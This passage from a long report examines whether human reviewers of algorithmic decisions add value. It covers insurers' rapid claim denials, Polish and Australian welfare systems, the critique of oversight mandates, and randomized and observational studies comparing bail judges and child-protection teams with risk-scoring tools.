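Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027. Like California's AB 1979, it mostly protects a person's ability to reverse the system's output, so a system can meet the design requirements even if the person overseeing it never reverses anything.

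### Courts and weapons

The leading American judgment on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner kept its workings secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons for the sentence, and reports that contain a score must include warnings about the tool's limits. A judge can meet the first requirement by citing the seriousness of the offense, which they would have mentioned anyway, so it may be unclear from the written reasons how much the score mattered. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name, including AI-generated text, but does not settle how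 carefully they must check it.

For weapons, the main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive allows some systems to select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, although people often read it as requiring that approval. The judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where and for how long to use the weapon. For certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must also approve both development and deployment. Because the directive is department policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

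### How a review becomes a formality

When a Georgia House committee discussed *S. B. 444* in March 2026, Representative Todd Jones objected that a clinical peer could "review it for a microsecond and sign it without truly making that review." The bill's sponsor, Senator Kay Kirkpatrick, a retired orthopedic surgeon, wanted a doctor to look at the information before an insurer refused treatment. An earlier version of the bill said that AI could not be the "sole basis" for a denial or supersede the clinical peer's judgment. The final version still protects that judgment, but it replaces the "sole basis" rule with a required review in which a clinical peer participates. This makes the order of events clearer, but Jones's objection still stands because the bill sets no minimum review time and does not list anything the peer must read.

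In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system to find claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on a list. Cigna's doctors could then sign off on denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was a simple way to speed up payments and did not use AI. It also said that the system did not deny anyone care because it applied after treatment, but a denial could still leave the patient with the bill.

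At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for the two months. No insurer would hire that many doctors to save money on small claims. So the volume of cases often determines the quality of review in advance, and telling reviewers to be more careful makes little difference if the number of cases and staff stays the same.

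California's law would be harder to satisfy with such quick reviews, because the clinician has to consider the patient's history and circumstances, which nobody can do in a second. The reviews might satisfy Georgia's law, since a doctor took part in every denial.

Defaults add to the effect of volume. Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it takes a written explanation or a supervisor's approval, as it did for mandatory flags in Allegheny County. These hurdles can help when the algorithm is usually right and people tend to override it for weak reasons. But they also make errors harder to correct, and a reviewer with a long queue will mostly make the effort only when the error is glaring.

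Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Advisers could change the category, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. The report also describes results presented in a way that made them difficult to check, and some local managers who discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

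The override rate doesn't measure how many of the categories were wrong, because advisers would have had little to change if the algorithm had been almost perfect. But a system that sorts people by facts such as age, education and work history can easily miss what an adviser learns by talking to them, and a ban on overrides prevents advisers from correcting even obvious mistakes.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for validating the notices and could stop mistaken ones. But TechDispatch recounts that many processed notices without a proper review because they were under pressure to meet performance targets, and management valued the number of notices more than their accuracy.

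The Polish and Australian cases are more convincing than evidence that people merely agree with an algorithm, because there is evidence of what kept reviewers from disagreeing. TechDispatch also cites HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to classify suspects' risk of reoffending, and calls it a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its recommendations. But the officers may have followed them because they agreed with them.

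### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Formal review may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight those policies expect. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, which an agency can avoid by adding a token human. Others let people override the software, although people often do this badly. A third group requires "meaningful" human involvement, usually without evidence that the proposed safeguards, such as explanations or training, help people catch errors better.

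Green's more serious criticism is that these policies legitimize flawed tools. An agency can defend an inaccurate or discriminatory algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer as a safeguard, which makes it harder for critics to argue against using the tool at all. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require the agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adoption.

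The EDPS reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. TechDispatch lists twelve wrong assumptions about human oversight, and the two about technology are that systems will stay within the conditions they were designed for, and that they will hand over unusual cases to a person. Seven more concern how people and systems interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
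- The human has the authority to decide.
- A human and a machine together work better than either alone.
- The human has suitable means to override the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for the system's defects.

The last three are that the people themselves know what to do, can do it and have intentions that fit the role. Robodebt is the example for intentions, although the problem there was more that the employer rewarded speed than that employees meant harm.

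The list is a warning rather than a set of findings. A human and a machine together sometimes work better than either alone, and explanations sometimes help. But it is wrong to take these benefits for granted, as a legislature does when it requires a reviewer without asking for evidence about the review. The assumption about defects is closest to Green's argument, since TechDispatch warns that organizations may test their systems less thoroughly if they expect people to catch the errors.

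The best reply to Green is that the failure of bad reviews doesn't discredit good ones, and that removing the requirement would often leave the tool in use with no reviewer. Health insurers had a financial reason to automate denials before any state required a clinician to review them. Without that requirement, an insurer wouldn't have to pay a clinician for even the 1.2 seconds of review. Reviewers with enough time and the original records can also catch serious errors, as hotline workers in Allegheny County did.

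A legal duty to review also gives people something to enforce. Patients in California sued Cigna within months of the report about its denials, arguing that its doctors had not really reviewed their claims. If the law had let software deny claims by itself, it would not have mattered how quickly the doctors signed the denials.

This reply works only where somebody can tell a real review from a false one. It also does not answer much of Green's argument, because a diligent reviewer does not make an unfit tool acceptable. An agency should have to show that a decision aid is accurate enough before relying on reviewers to catch the remaining errors. TechDispatch similarly treats oversight as one safeguard among several. It proposes that organizations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is making the decisions, and therefore build in effective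 oversight.

### Signs of a real review

TechDispatch, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means to intervene, relevant information, the authority to override the algorithm, and intentions that fit the role. Intentions are hard to observe, but an auditor can check the other three, as well as how long the reviewer spends on each case and how often they disagree with the algorithm.

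Review time is the easiest to check. An auditor can divide the hours that reviewers worked by the number of cases they signed, and compare the result with how long it takes to read a typical file. None of the five insurance laws sets a minimum review time. Utah will require insurers to report the average and median time between receiving a request and deciding it, but this includes the time a request spends waiting. If a request waited six days and a reviewer then denied it in one second, it would count as six days, and the one-second review would not show. Insurers' software could record when a reviewer opened the file and which documents they read. An open file doesn't prove that the reviewer is considering it, but an average of one second would suggest that reviewers aren't reading the files.

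The reviewer also needs information beyond the software's recommendation. Washington State's SB 5395, in force since June 2026, requires the person reviewing a possible denial to look at the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). A written reason that mentions a specific fact from the patient's file is some evidence that the reviewer read the file, but a language model can now write such a reason as easily as a doctor can. Checking whether reviewers notice facts that the software lacked or got wrong is therefore a better test.

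A reviewer's power to disagree with an algorithm depends on both the rules and what happens to reviewers who use that power. A reviewer who needs a manager's permission to approve a claim, but not to deny it, does not have an equal choice. An auditor can check whether reviewers who often override the algorithm get worse evaluations, lower bonuses or fewer assignments. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but TechDispatch notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. Without that power, even good expert advice cannot count as a review.

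The override rate is the most tempting measure, and the easiest to misread. Suppose an algorithm's recommendation is wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewers catch a share s of those errors, and wrongly override a share f of the correct recommendations. The override rate is then

r = e × s + (1 − e) × f.

If an algorithm is wrong 10 percent of the time, and reviewers catch half of the errors and wrongly override 2 percent of the correct recommendations, they will override 6.8 percent of all recommendations. In Poland, advisers changed 0.58 percent of the categories. If 10 percent of the categories were wrong, the advisers corrected at most 5.8 percent of the errors, even if every change they made was right. But if only 0.5 percent were wrong, they could have corrected every error.

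We can therefore judge whether an override rate is plausible only by comparing it with an independent estimate of how often the algorithm errs. A high rate is not reassuring by itself either, because f may be large. Reviewers could meet an override quota by reversing recommendations at random, which would satisfy an inspector but make decisions worse.

Appeals provide a rough check on reviewers. If reviewers reverse 1 percent of an algorithm's proposed denials, but 40 percent of appealed denials are overturned, the reviewers are probably missing errors. The two rates are not directly comparable, because patients may appeal only when they have a strong case, and their doctors may submit new evidence. Utah will make insurers publish the number and outcomes of appeals, and Washington will make them report the percentage of denials made with the help of AI. Neither figure shows how often reviewers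 disagreed with the software. To calculate that, an insurer would have to keep the software's original recommendation alongside the final decision, including when the reviewer changed a proposed denial to an approval.

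## Bail: whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

Researchers have studied overrides more closely in bail than in any other legal decision, mainly because bail decisions are easy to score. In many courts, a bail judge may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or get arrested again before the case ends, though Wisconsin also lets a commissioner weigh the gravity of the offense. Virginia's sentencing judges, by comparison, could weigh desert, youth and mercy against risk. Courts record missed court dates and new arrests for every defendant they release. Large courts also tend to assign cases by shift, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, and a difference in their results probably comes from the judges rather than the cases.

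### The Public Safety Assessment

The two randomized trials described below tested the PSA, the tool that scored Eddie Armstrong in Dane County. Its nine inputs include age but not race, gender, or any other demographic fact. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and to have been rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

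Dozens of American jurisdictions use the same scores, but each writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation. The same record can therefore lead to a recommendation of release in one county and cash bail in another. The judge's printout lists the scores, each input's value and the past events behind it, and the recommendation. Judges can therefore check the inputs for mistakes, which the hotline workers in Allegheny County could not do on their screens.

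Pretrial risk tools are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six of them, including the PSA. The tools correctly identified which of two defendants would have the bad outcome 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for Virginia's sentencing tool. Even a tool that is right 73 percent of the time makes many errors that a judge with good private information could correct.

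### An algorithm against New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined whether an algorithm could have made better choices than New York City's judges about which defendants to release. The algorithm was trained to predict missed court dates. It combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it.

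Researchers could not score all of the algorithm's choices directly, because some of the people it would have released had stayed in jail, and no one knows whether they would have missed court. One way around this is to compare lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The conduct of all 90 is on record. Researchers can count the 10 with the highest predicted risk as jailed, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of these 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge did.

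In a simulation of the algorithm as city policy, crime fell by up to about 25 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or the jail population fell by up to about 42 percent with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and so did the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail.

These are upper figures from a simulation, and a policy for the whole city has to include people whom even lenient judges kept in jail. The study compared the algorithm alone with judges deciding for themselves, so it does not show what happens when a judge sees a score and can override it, which is how courts use these tools.

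### Comparing judges with the tool they overrode

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied that arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had received risk scores since the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

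The city built its own tool, which gave defendants up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, then converted each total to a score from 1 to 6. The tool recommended detention whenever the new-arrest score was 6, regardless of the other score, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. It recommended release in all other cases, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

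An override can reflect a different threshold or a different view of who is risky, and the researchers wanted to measure only the second. So they compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

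Δ = M(judge) − M(tool),

where M is the share of released defendants who go on to misconduct. A judge who is simply more lenient than the tool, but ranks defendants the same way, has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge ranks them worse than the tool does.

M(judge) can be calculated from the records, but M(tool) has to be estimated because judges jailed some of the people the tool would have released. The researchers started with all defendants and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. The release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to more than 95 percent. The researchers then drew a line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where judges are no longer selecting whom to release. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent if every defendant were released.

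They repeated this using only defendants at or below a given score. For the people the tool recommended releasing, the line reached 13.8 percent. They varied the cutoff to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70 percent to 100 percent. At low cutoffs, the line did not have to extend far beyond the data because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

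Some judges had only a little over 100 cases, so chance could make them look much better or worse than the tool. As a last step, the researchers therefore adjusted for sampling error and reported the share of judges who did worse than the tool, without trying to identify which judges those were.

### How many judges did better than the tool

The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and the rest did better. An estimated 69 percent of judges would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of people at random. Letting the tool decide at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented an estimated 300 offenses a year.

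In the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version, Angelova and colleagues still report that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, and that most made overrides no better than random. The figures of 2.4 points and 69 percent come from the 2023 working paper.

The claim about randomness is the most surprising and the least certain. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 went on to misconduct. If judges had released all 100, the estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent implies between 14 and 15 cases. The 17 jailed defendants would then have added only one or two cases, a rate of roughly 9 percent, which would mean that judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. That is possible, but the 14.7 percent has a standard error of one percentage point, so the jailed group may well have been as risky as the released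 one. The 69 percent has a standard error of 14 points.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more robust. Its standard error is 6 points, and it held when the researchers changed how they extended the line and when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse. The researchers also looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, in case judges were favoring some defendants for reasons the law did not allow. In each group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

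The 10 percent of judges who did better amount to about six out of 62, and given the same margin of error, the true number could be close to zero or twice as high. The best evidence that some judges really are better is that performance lasted, which luck would not explain. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, results in the first half predicted results in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

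A model like the one that Kleinberg and colleagues built, using the same inputs as the city's tool, lowered misconduct by an average of 0.4 points more than the tool did. About 95 percent of judges did worse than that model. The 0.4-point improvement is small compared with the 2.4 points that judges' overrides added to misconduct, so in this city a better model mattered less than how judges used the existing one.

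### What the better judges attended to

To study the better judges, Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 percent chance that the judge did worse than the tool, and classed everyone else as high-skill. Some high-skill judges probably did worse than the tool too. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool would have had, while the low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points higher.

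High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool about equally often and at the same points on its scale. They also responded to the recorded facts in the same way. Models trained to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from something outside the tool's inputs.

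Much of what the judges knew came from a printed report. Besides the scores, it gave the defendant's address, phone number, race and gender, a description of the charges, and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The judges generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attended.

Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whom an officer had warned about or who were charged with violence against an adult, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

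Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The case had nothing to do with the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested. Among all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for nonwhite defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, and misconduct had not measurably fallen in the meantime.

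In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances when setting cash bail, and less to race, than the others did. A judge who doesn't consider what a defendant can pay may jail someone harmless over a small sum while a riskier defendant pays and goes free.

None of this fully explains the high-skill judges' success. Even after the researchers added the report's coded details to the imitation, it accounted for almost none of these judges' advantage over the tool. The judges had little information besides the report, so it remains unclear what the high-skill ones noticed in it.

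Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may not come from prediction. At the same risk score, they were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will appear better at choosing whom to release even if they are not. The method cannot detect this because it assumes that a defendant would behave the same after release whatever the judge ordered, an assumption that a triage score does not make. Choosing the right conditions is still useful, but a court could also build those choices into its recommendations.

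A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Experience, party, gender, race and a law degree did not predict skill. The only background factor with a statistically significant effect was having been a police officer. Former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that is a weak basis for deciding who gets the final say.

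*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how often private information affects bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. The study covered 22,361 cases before 21 magistrates. For each magistrate, the researchers generated every simple rule that fitted the court data well, then looked for decisions that none of those rules could reproduce. These made up between 2 and 33 percent of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and traced every one to clerical errors, charges in other counties that were missing from the data, or details the magistrate mentioned at the hearing.

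These are the cases in which a person might know better than an algorithm. But the study did not examine what the defendants did afterward, so it cannot show that the magistrates were right. It also found that a magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. Facts missing from the data would lower both figures, so the gap between them probably reflects differences between magistrates, which have no bearing on a defendant's risk.

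### Dane County: the printout changed little

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial, in which one commissioner made the decisions and saw the algorithm's printout in randomly selected cases. They counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond.

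Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but randomization makes it possible to measure the printout's effect on it. Suppose each group has 1,000 arrestees, and the commissioner gives signature bonds to 600 people who behave and 150 who do not without the printout, and to 620 and 140 with it. The printout group has 10 fewer errors of the first kind. Because the court assigned cases at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. In the printout group, 20 more of them get signature bonds, so 20 fewer face cash bail unnecessarily. The printout has therefore prevented 30 errors, even though the total number of errors in either group is unknown.

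In the real trial, the error rate did not change, partly because the printout moved only a few decisions toward the tool's recommendations. In the preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the commissioner's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases without the printout and 24 percent with it. He demanded cash in about 25 percent of cases either way. With so few decisions changed, even a very good tool could not have improved accuracy much.

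The algorithm alone did worse than the commissioner, although it decided no arrestee's case by itself in the trial. The reasoning is easiest to follow in the 943 cases where he did not see its printout. He gave a signature bond in 195 cases where the algorithm recommended cash, and demanded cash in 89 where it recommended a signature bond. They agreed in the rest, so any difference in their error rates must come from these 284 cases.

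The 195 went home, so their conduct is on record. If m of them misbehaved, the commissioner was wrong m times and the tool 195 − m times. Nobody knows how the other 89 would have behaved on a signature bond, but the best case for the tool is that all of them would have behaved. The commissioner would then have been wrong 89 times and the tool never. Even so, the tool makes more errors in total if

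195 − m > m + 89,

which means that m is below 53. If fewer than about 27 percent of the 195 misbehaved, the commissioner beats the tool whatever the 89 would have done.

Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this argument by using both groups and the recorded facts of each case. The tool's error rate was significantly higher than the commissioner's for missed court dates and new violent crime, whether or not the commissioner saw the printout. This was mainly because following the tool would have meant requiring cash bail from more people who did not need it.

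They also tested a language model as the decision-maker, and it too did worse than the commissioner. That result was already in the October 2024 preprint, so the model dates from 2024 or earlier. Because models have improved a great deal since then, the result is weak evidence about how a current one would do on the same files.

The data are interim, and the researchers present their findings as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final results. The trial also included only one commissioner, so it cannot show how much judges differ. If he was unusually good, the tool would have compared more favorably with most of his colleagues.

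### Utah: judges much harsher than the tool

A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, covered 9,855 first arrests. Judges ruled on paper files without a hearing and received the PSA in about half of the cases. They were far harsher than the tool, whereas in Dane County the tool was harsher than the commissioner. The percentages below show the gap in Utah and are calculated from the counts and rates that Imai and colleagues report. "Release" means that the judge did not require cash.

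| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 80% | 72% |
| Release when the tool recommended against it | 15% | 16% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 82% | 76% |
| New arrest within two years, all cases | 16% | 17% |

The first row is the number of cases with both a release recommendation and cash bail, divided by the number with a release recommendation. These made up 52.7 and 66.0 percent of cases without the PSA, and 46.1 and 64.1 percent with it. Judges who saw a release recommendation still required cash bail in more than 7 out of 10 cases.

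In the group without the PSA, 14.0 percent of defendants who faced cash bail despite a recommendation to release had a new arrest, compared with 9.8 percent of those whom both the judge and the tool would release. Judges may have based these harsh overrides on real risk they spotted in the police officer's account. But cash bail can also cause crime, and the raw percentages are consistent with either explanation.

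Whether the PSA helped depends on how bad cash bail is compared with a new arrest. Let c be the cost of one demand for cash, with a new arrest costing 1. The PSA reduced cash bail by 5.3 points and came with 0.8 points more new arrests, so it was worth having if

5.3 × c > 0.8,

or if c is more than about 0.15. On that estimate, anyone who thinks that six or seven demands for cash do at least as much harm as one new arrest should want judges to see the PSA. However, 0.8 points is a small enough difference to be chance. If the PSA caused no extra arrests, it was worth having at any positive c. If it caused 2 points more, c would have to be nearly 0.4.

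Imai and colleagues did this more carefully, adjusting for everything in the judges' files and trying many weights, and found a similar answer. As they counted cash bail as more harmful, judges did better with the PSA under a wider range of the other weights, because the PSA made them more lenient. Adding a little regret for needless bail also tended to favor the PSA, but less so as they added more. For many combinations of weights, the data were inconclusive.

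The researchers also looked for the best policy that a decision tree could express with at most two questions per defendant. As the weights on bail and regret increased, the estimated performance of this policy fell much less than that of the judges, whether or not the judges had the PSA. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, because the researchers built a new tree for each set of weights, while the judges had made their decisions years earlier without knowing they would be scored that way.

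Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider review that decision aids have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. The effects in Utah and Dane County were also modest at most. Albright found a larger shift toward leniency in Kentucky when the legislature put its own authority behind a recommendation, so a tool's influence may depend less on its accuracy than on who endorses it.

### Why the studies disagree

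The algorithms did better than most judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the commissioner in Dane County, though the comparisons differed between studies.

| Study | Arrangements compared | Threshold for the algorithm | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, New York | Human alone, algorithm alone | Set to match judges' release rates | Algorithm alone |
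| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | Human with algorithm, algorithm alone | Set to match each judge's release rate | Algorithm alone, against about 90% of judges |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Dane County | All three | The county's own recommendations | Human, with or without the algorithm |
| Imai and colleagues, Utah | Mainly human alone, human with algorithm | The counties' own recommendations | Depends on the cost of bail |

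The choice of threshold alone can reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool rates 50 of 100 defendants as low risk, 30 as medium and 20 as high. If everyone were released, 5 of the low-risk defendants, 6 of the medium-risk and 8 of the high-risk would misbehave. The county's framework recommends cash bail for everyone rated medium or high risk. A judge requires it of only 20 people, 6 of whom would have misbehaved.

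| | People facing cash bail | Needless bail | Missed misconduct | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 13 | 27 |
| Tool, as the county uses it | 50 | 36 | 5 | 41 |
| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 20 | 12 | 11 | 23 |

The Dane County method compares the first two rows and shows that the judge makes fewer errors. The method used in the mid-Atlantic city compares the first row with the third and shows that the tool does better, since 13 of the 80 defendants the judge releases misbehave, compared with 11 of the 80 the tool would release. Both findings are correct because the tool ranks people better than the judge does but the county has set a bad cutoff for it.

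Something like this may have happened in Dane County, where the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the commissioner required it in 25 percent. In the mid-Atlantic city, the choice of threshold made little difference because the tool recommended releasing about 84 percent of defendants and judges released 83 percent. Applying the tool's recommendations there exactly as issued would still have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, compared with 15.9 percent under the judges' decisions.

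The results also depend on how each study counts errors. An error rate treats a needless demand for cash as being as bad as a missed crime. Under the threshold formula, cash bail is then right only for defendants whose risk is above 50 percent. Few defendants are that risky, so a harsher decision-maker will nearly always look less accurate. The effect is strongest for new violent crime, which is so rare that almost every demand for cash counts as a mistake. The tool's poor result in Dane County therefore partly reflects its harshness. Someone who considered a missed crime ten times as bad as a needless demand for cash might prefer the tool.

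The two places also differed in their tools and in what the decision-makers knew. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, and it performed nearly as well as modern machine learning. Dane County's tool, the PSA, uses the same points everywhere. The Dane County commissioner heard from both lawyers and read the police officer's account, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided from a report before anyone spoke. A person is more likely to improve on a tool when the tool is weaker or when the person has more information that the tool lacks.

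Ben-Michael and colleagues could test how much of the conflict is due to the threshold, because their method can evaluate any rule, including one that no court has used. They could raise the PSA's cutoff until it recommended cash bail in 25 percent of cases, the same share as the commissioner, and compare the two again. If the commissioner still had better results, he was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. If the tool had better results, the county could have kept its scores and changed only its framework.

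## Child protection and medicine: trials of experts with decision aids

Most of the judges in the bail studies decided alone, often within minutes. Child protection workers often decide in teams and have a caller's account that the algorithm has not seen, and doctors have trained for years to make the judgments that a medical algorithm imitates. Both fields are therefore good places to look for people with the final say improving on an algorithm. The results range from a reduction in child injuries to doctors scoring lower than the model they were consulting.

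### Screening teams in Colorado

*Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports the most encouraging evidence, from a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers met to decide which new reports to investigate. They read out the caller's account, looked up the family's history and talked until they all agreed. For some families, chosen at random, the team could also look up a risk score from 1 to 20. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

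The score estimated the chance that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. It drew on several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of them. Workers knew that the score did not use the new allegation. Their training included examples of when a score should not determine the decision. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history may score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Workers did not have to look at the score, but teams recorded it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

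Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report so that treatment an investigator had arranged would not count as new harm. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent, from 0.166 per child to about 0.132. An earlier version of the paper gave 29 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the 21 percent result narrowly misses the usual 5 percent standard. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

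For 11 percent of the children in the tool group, the team tried to look up the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without the tool, which supports the view that the score itself made the difference.

### The same number of investigations, but of different children

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports whether or not they had the tool. In both groups, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation.

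There are good reasons for this result, although it looks strange for a tool that reduced harm. The new allegation often determines what the agency must do, and the score does not include it. Many high-scoring children also had an open case, and 30 percent of those with the highest score had been through an investigation in the past year, so another visit might have added little. The workers may have been judging where a visit would help most, which a risk score, unlike a triage score, does not estimate.

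To find out whether teams chose better with the tool, Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom the teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment gave the two groups about the same danger at the start. If uninvestigated children came to less harm in the tool group, the teams there must have been better at recognizing which children were safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the tool group, although this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators also found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the other group. They did not normally know the score, so a more thorough search is unlikely to explain the difference.

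With the tool, teams were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and 4 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior." Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed workers to think about what had changed since. Almost all the benefits came in complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

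The results for race are promising but uncertain. Without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child with a similar score. With the tool, the rates were about equal. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed by an estimated 50 to 80 percent, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the changes were highly significant when tested together, but the researchers later traced that result to an error in how their software ran the test.

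### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial could not include an algorithm that decided alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best results such an algorithm could have achieved. They ranked the children in the group without the tool by score and assumed the algorithm would investigate the top 30 percent, the same share that the workers investigated.

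Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of these children have 60 hospital visits between them. The workers investigated 30 children, and the algorithm would also have picked 30, but only 10 children are in both groups. The outcome is already on record for those 10 and for the 50 whom neither would investigate. The workers investigated 20 children whom the algorithm would have left alone. The researchers assume that these 20 would have been no worse off without an investigation, which favors the algorithm.

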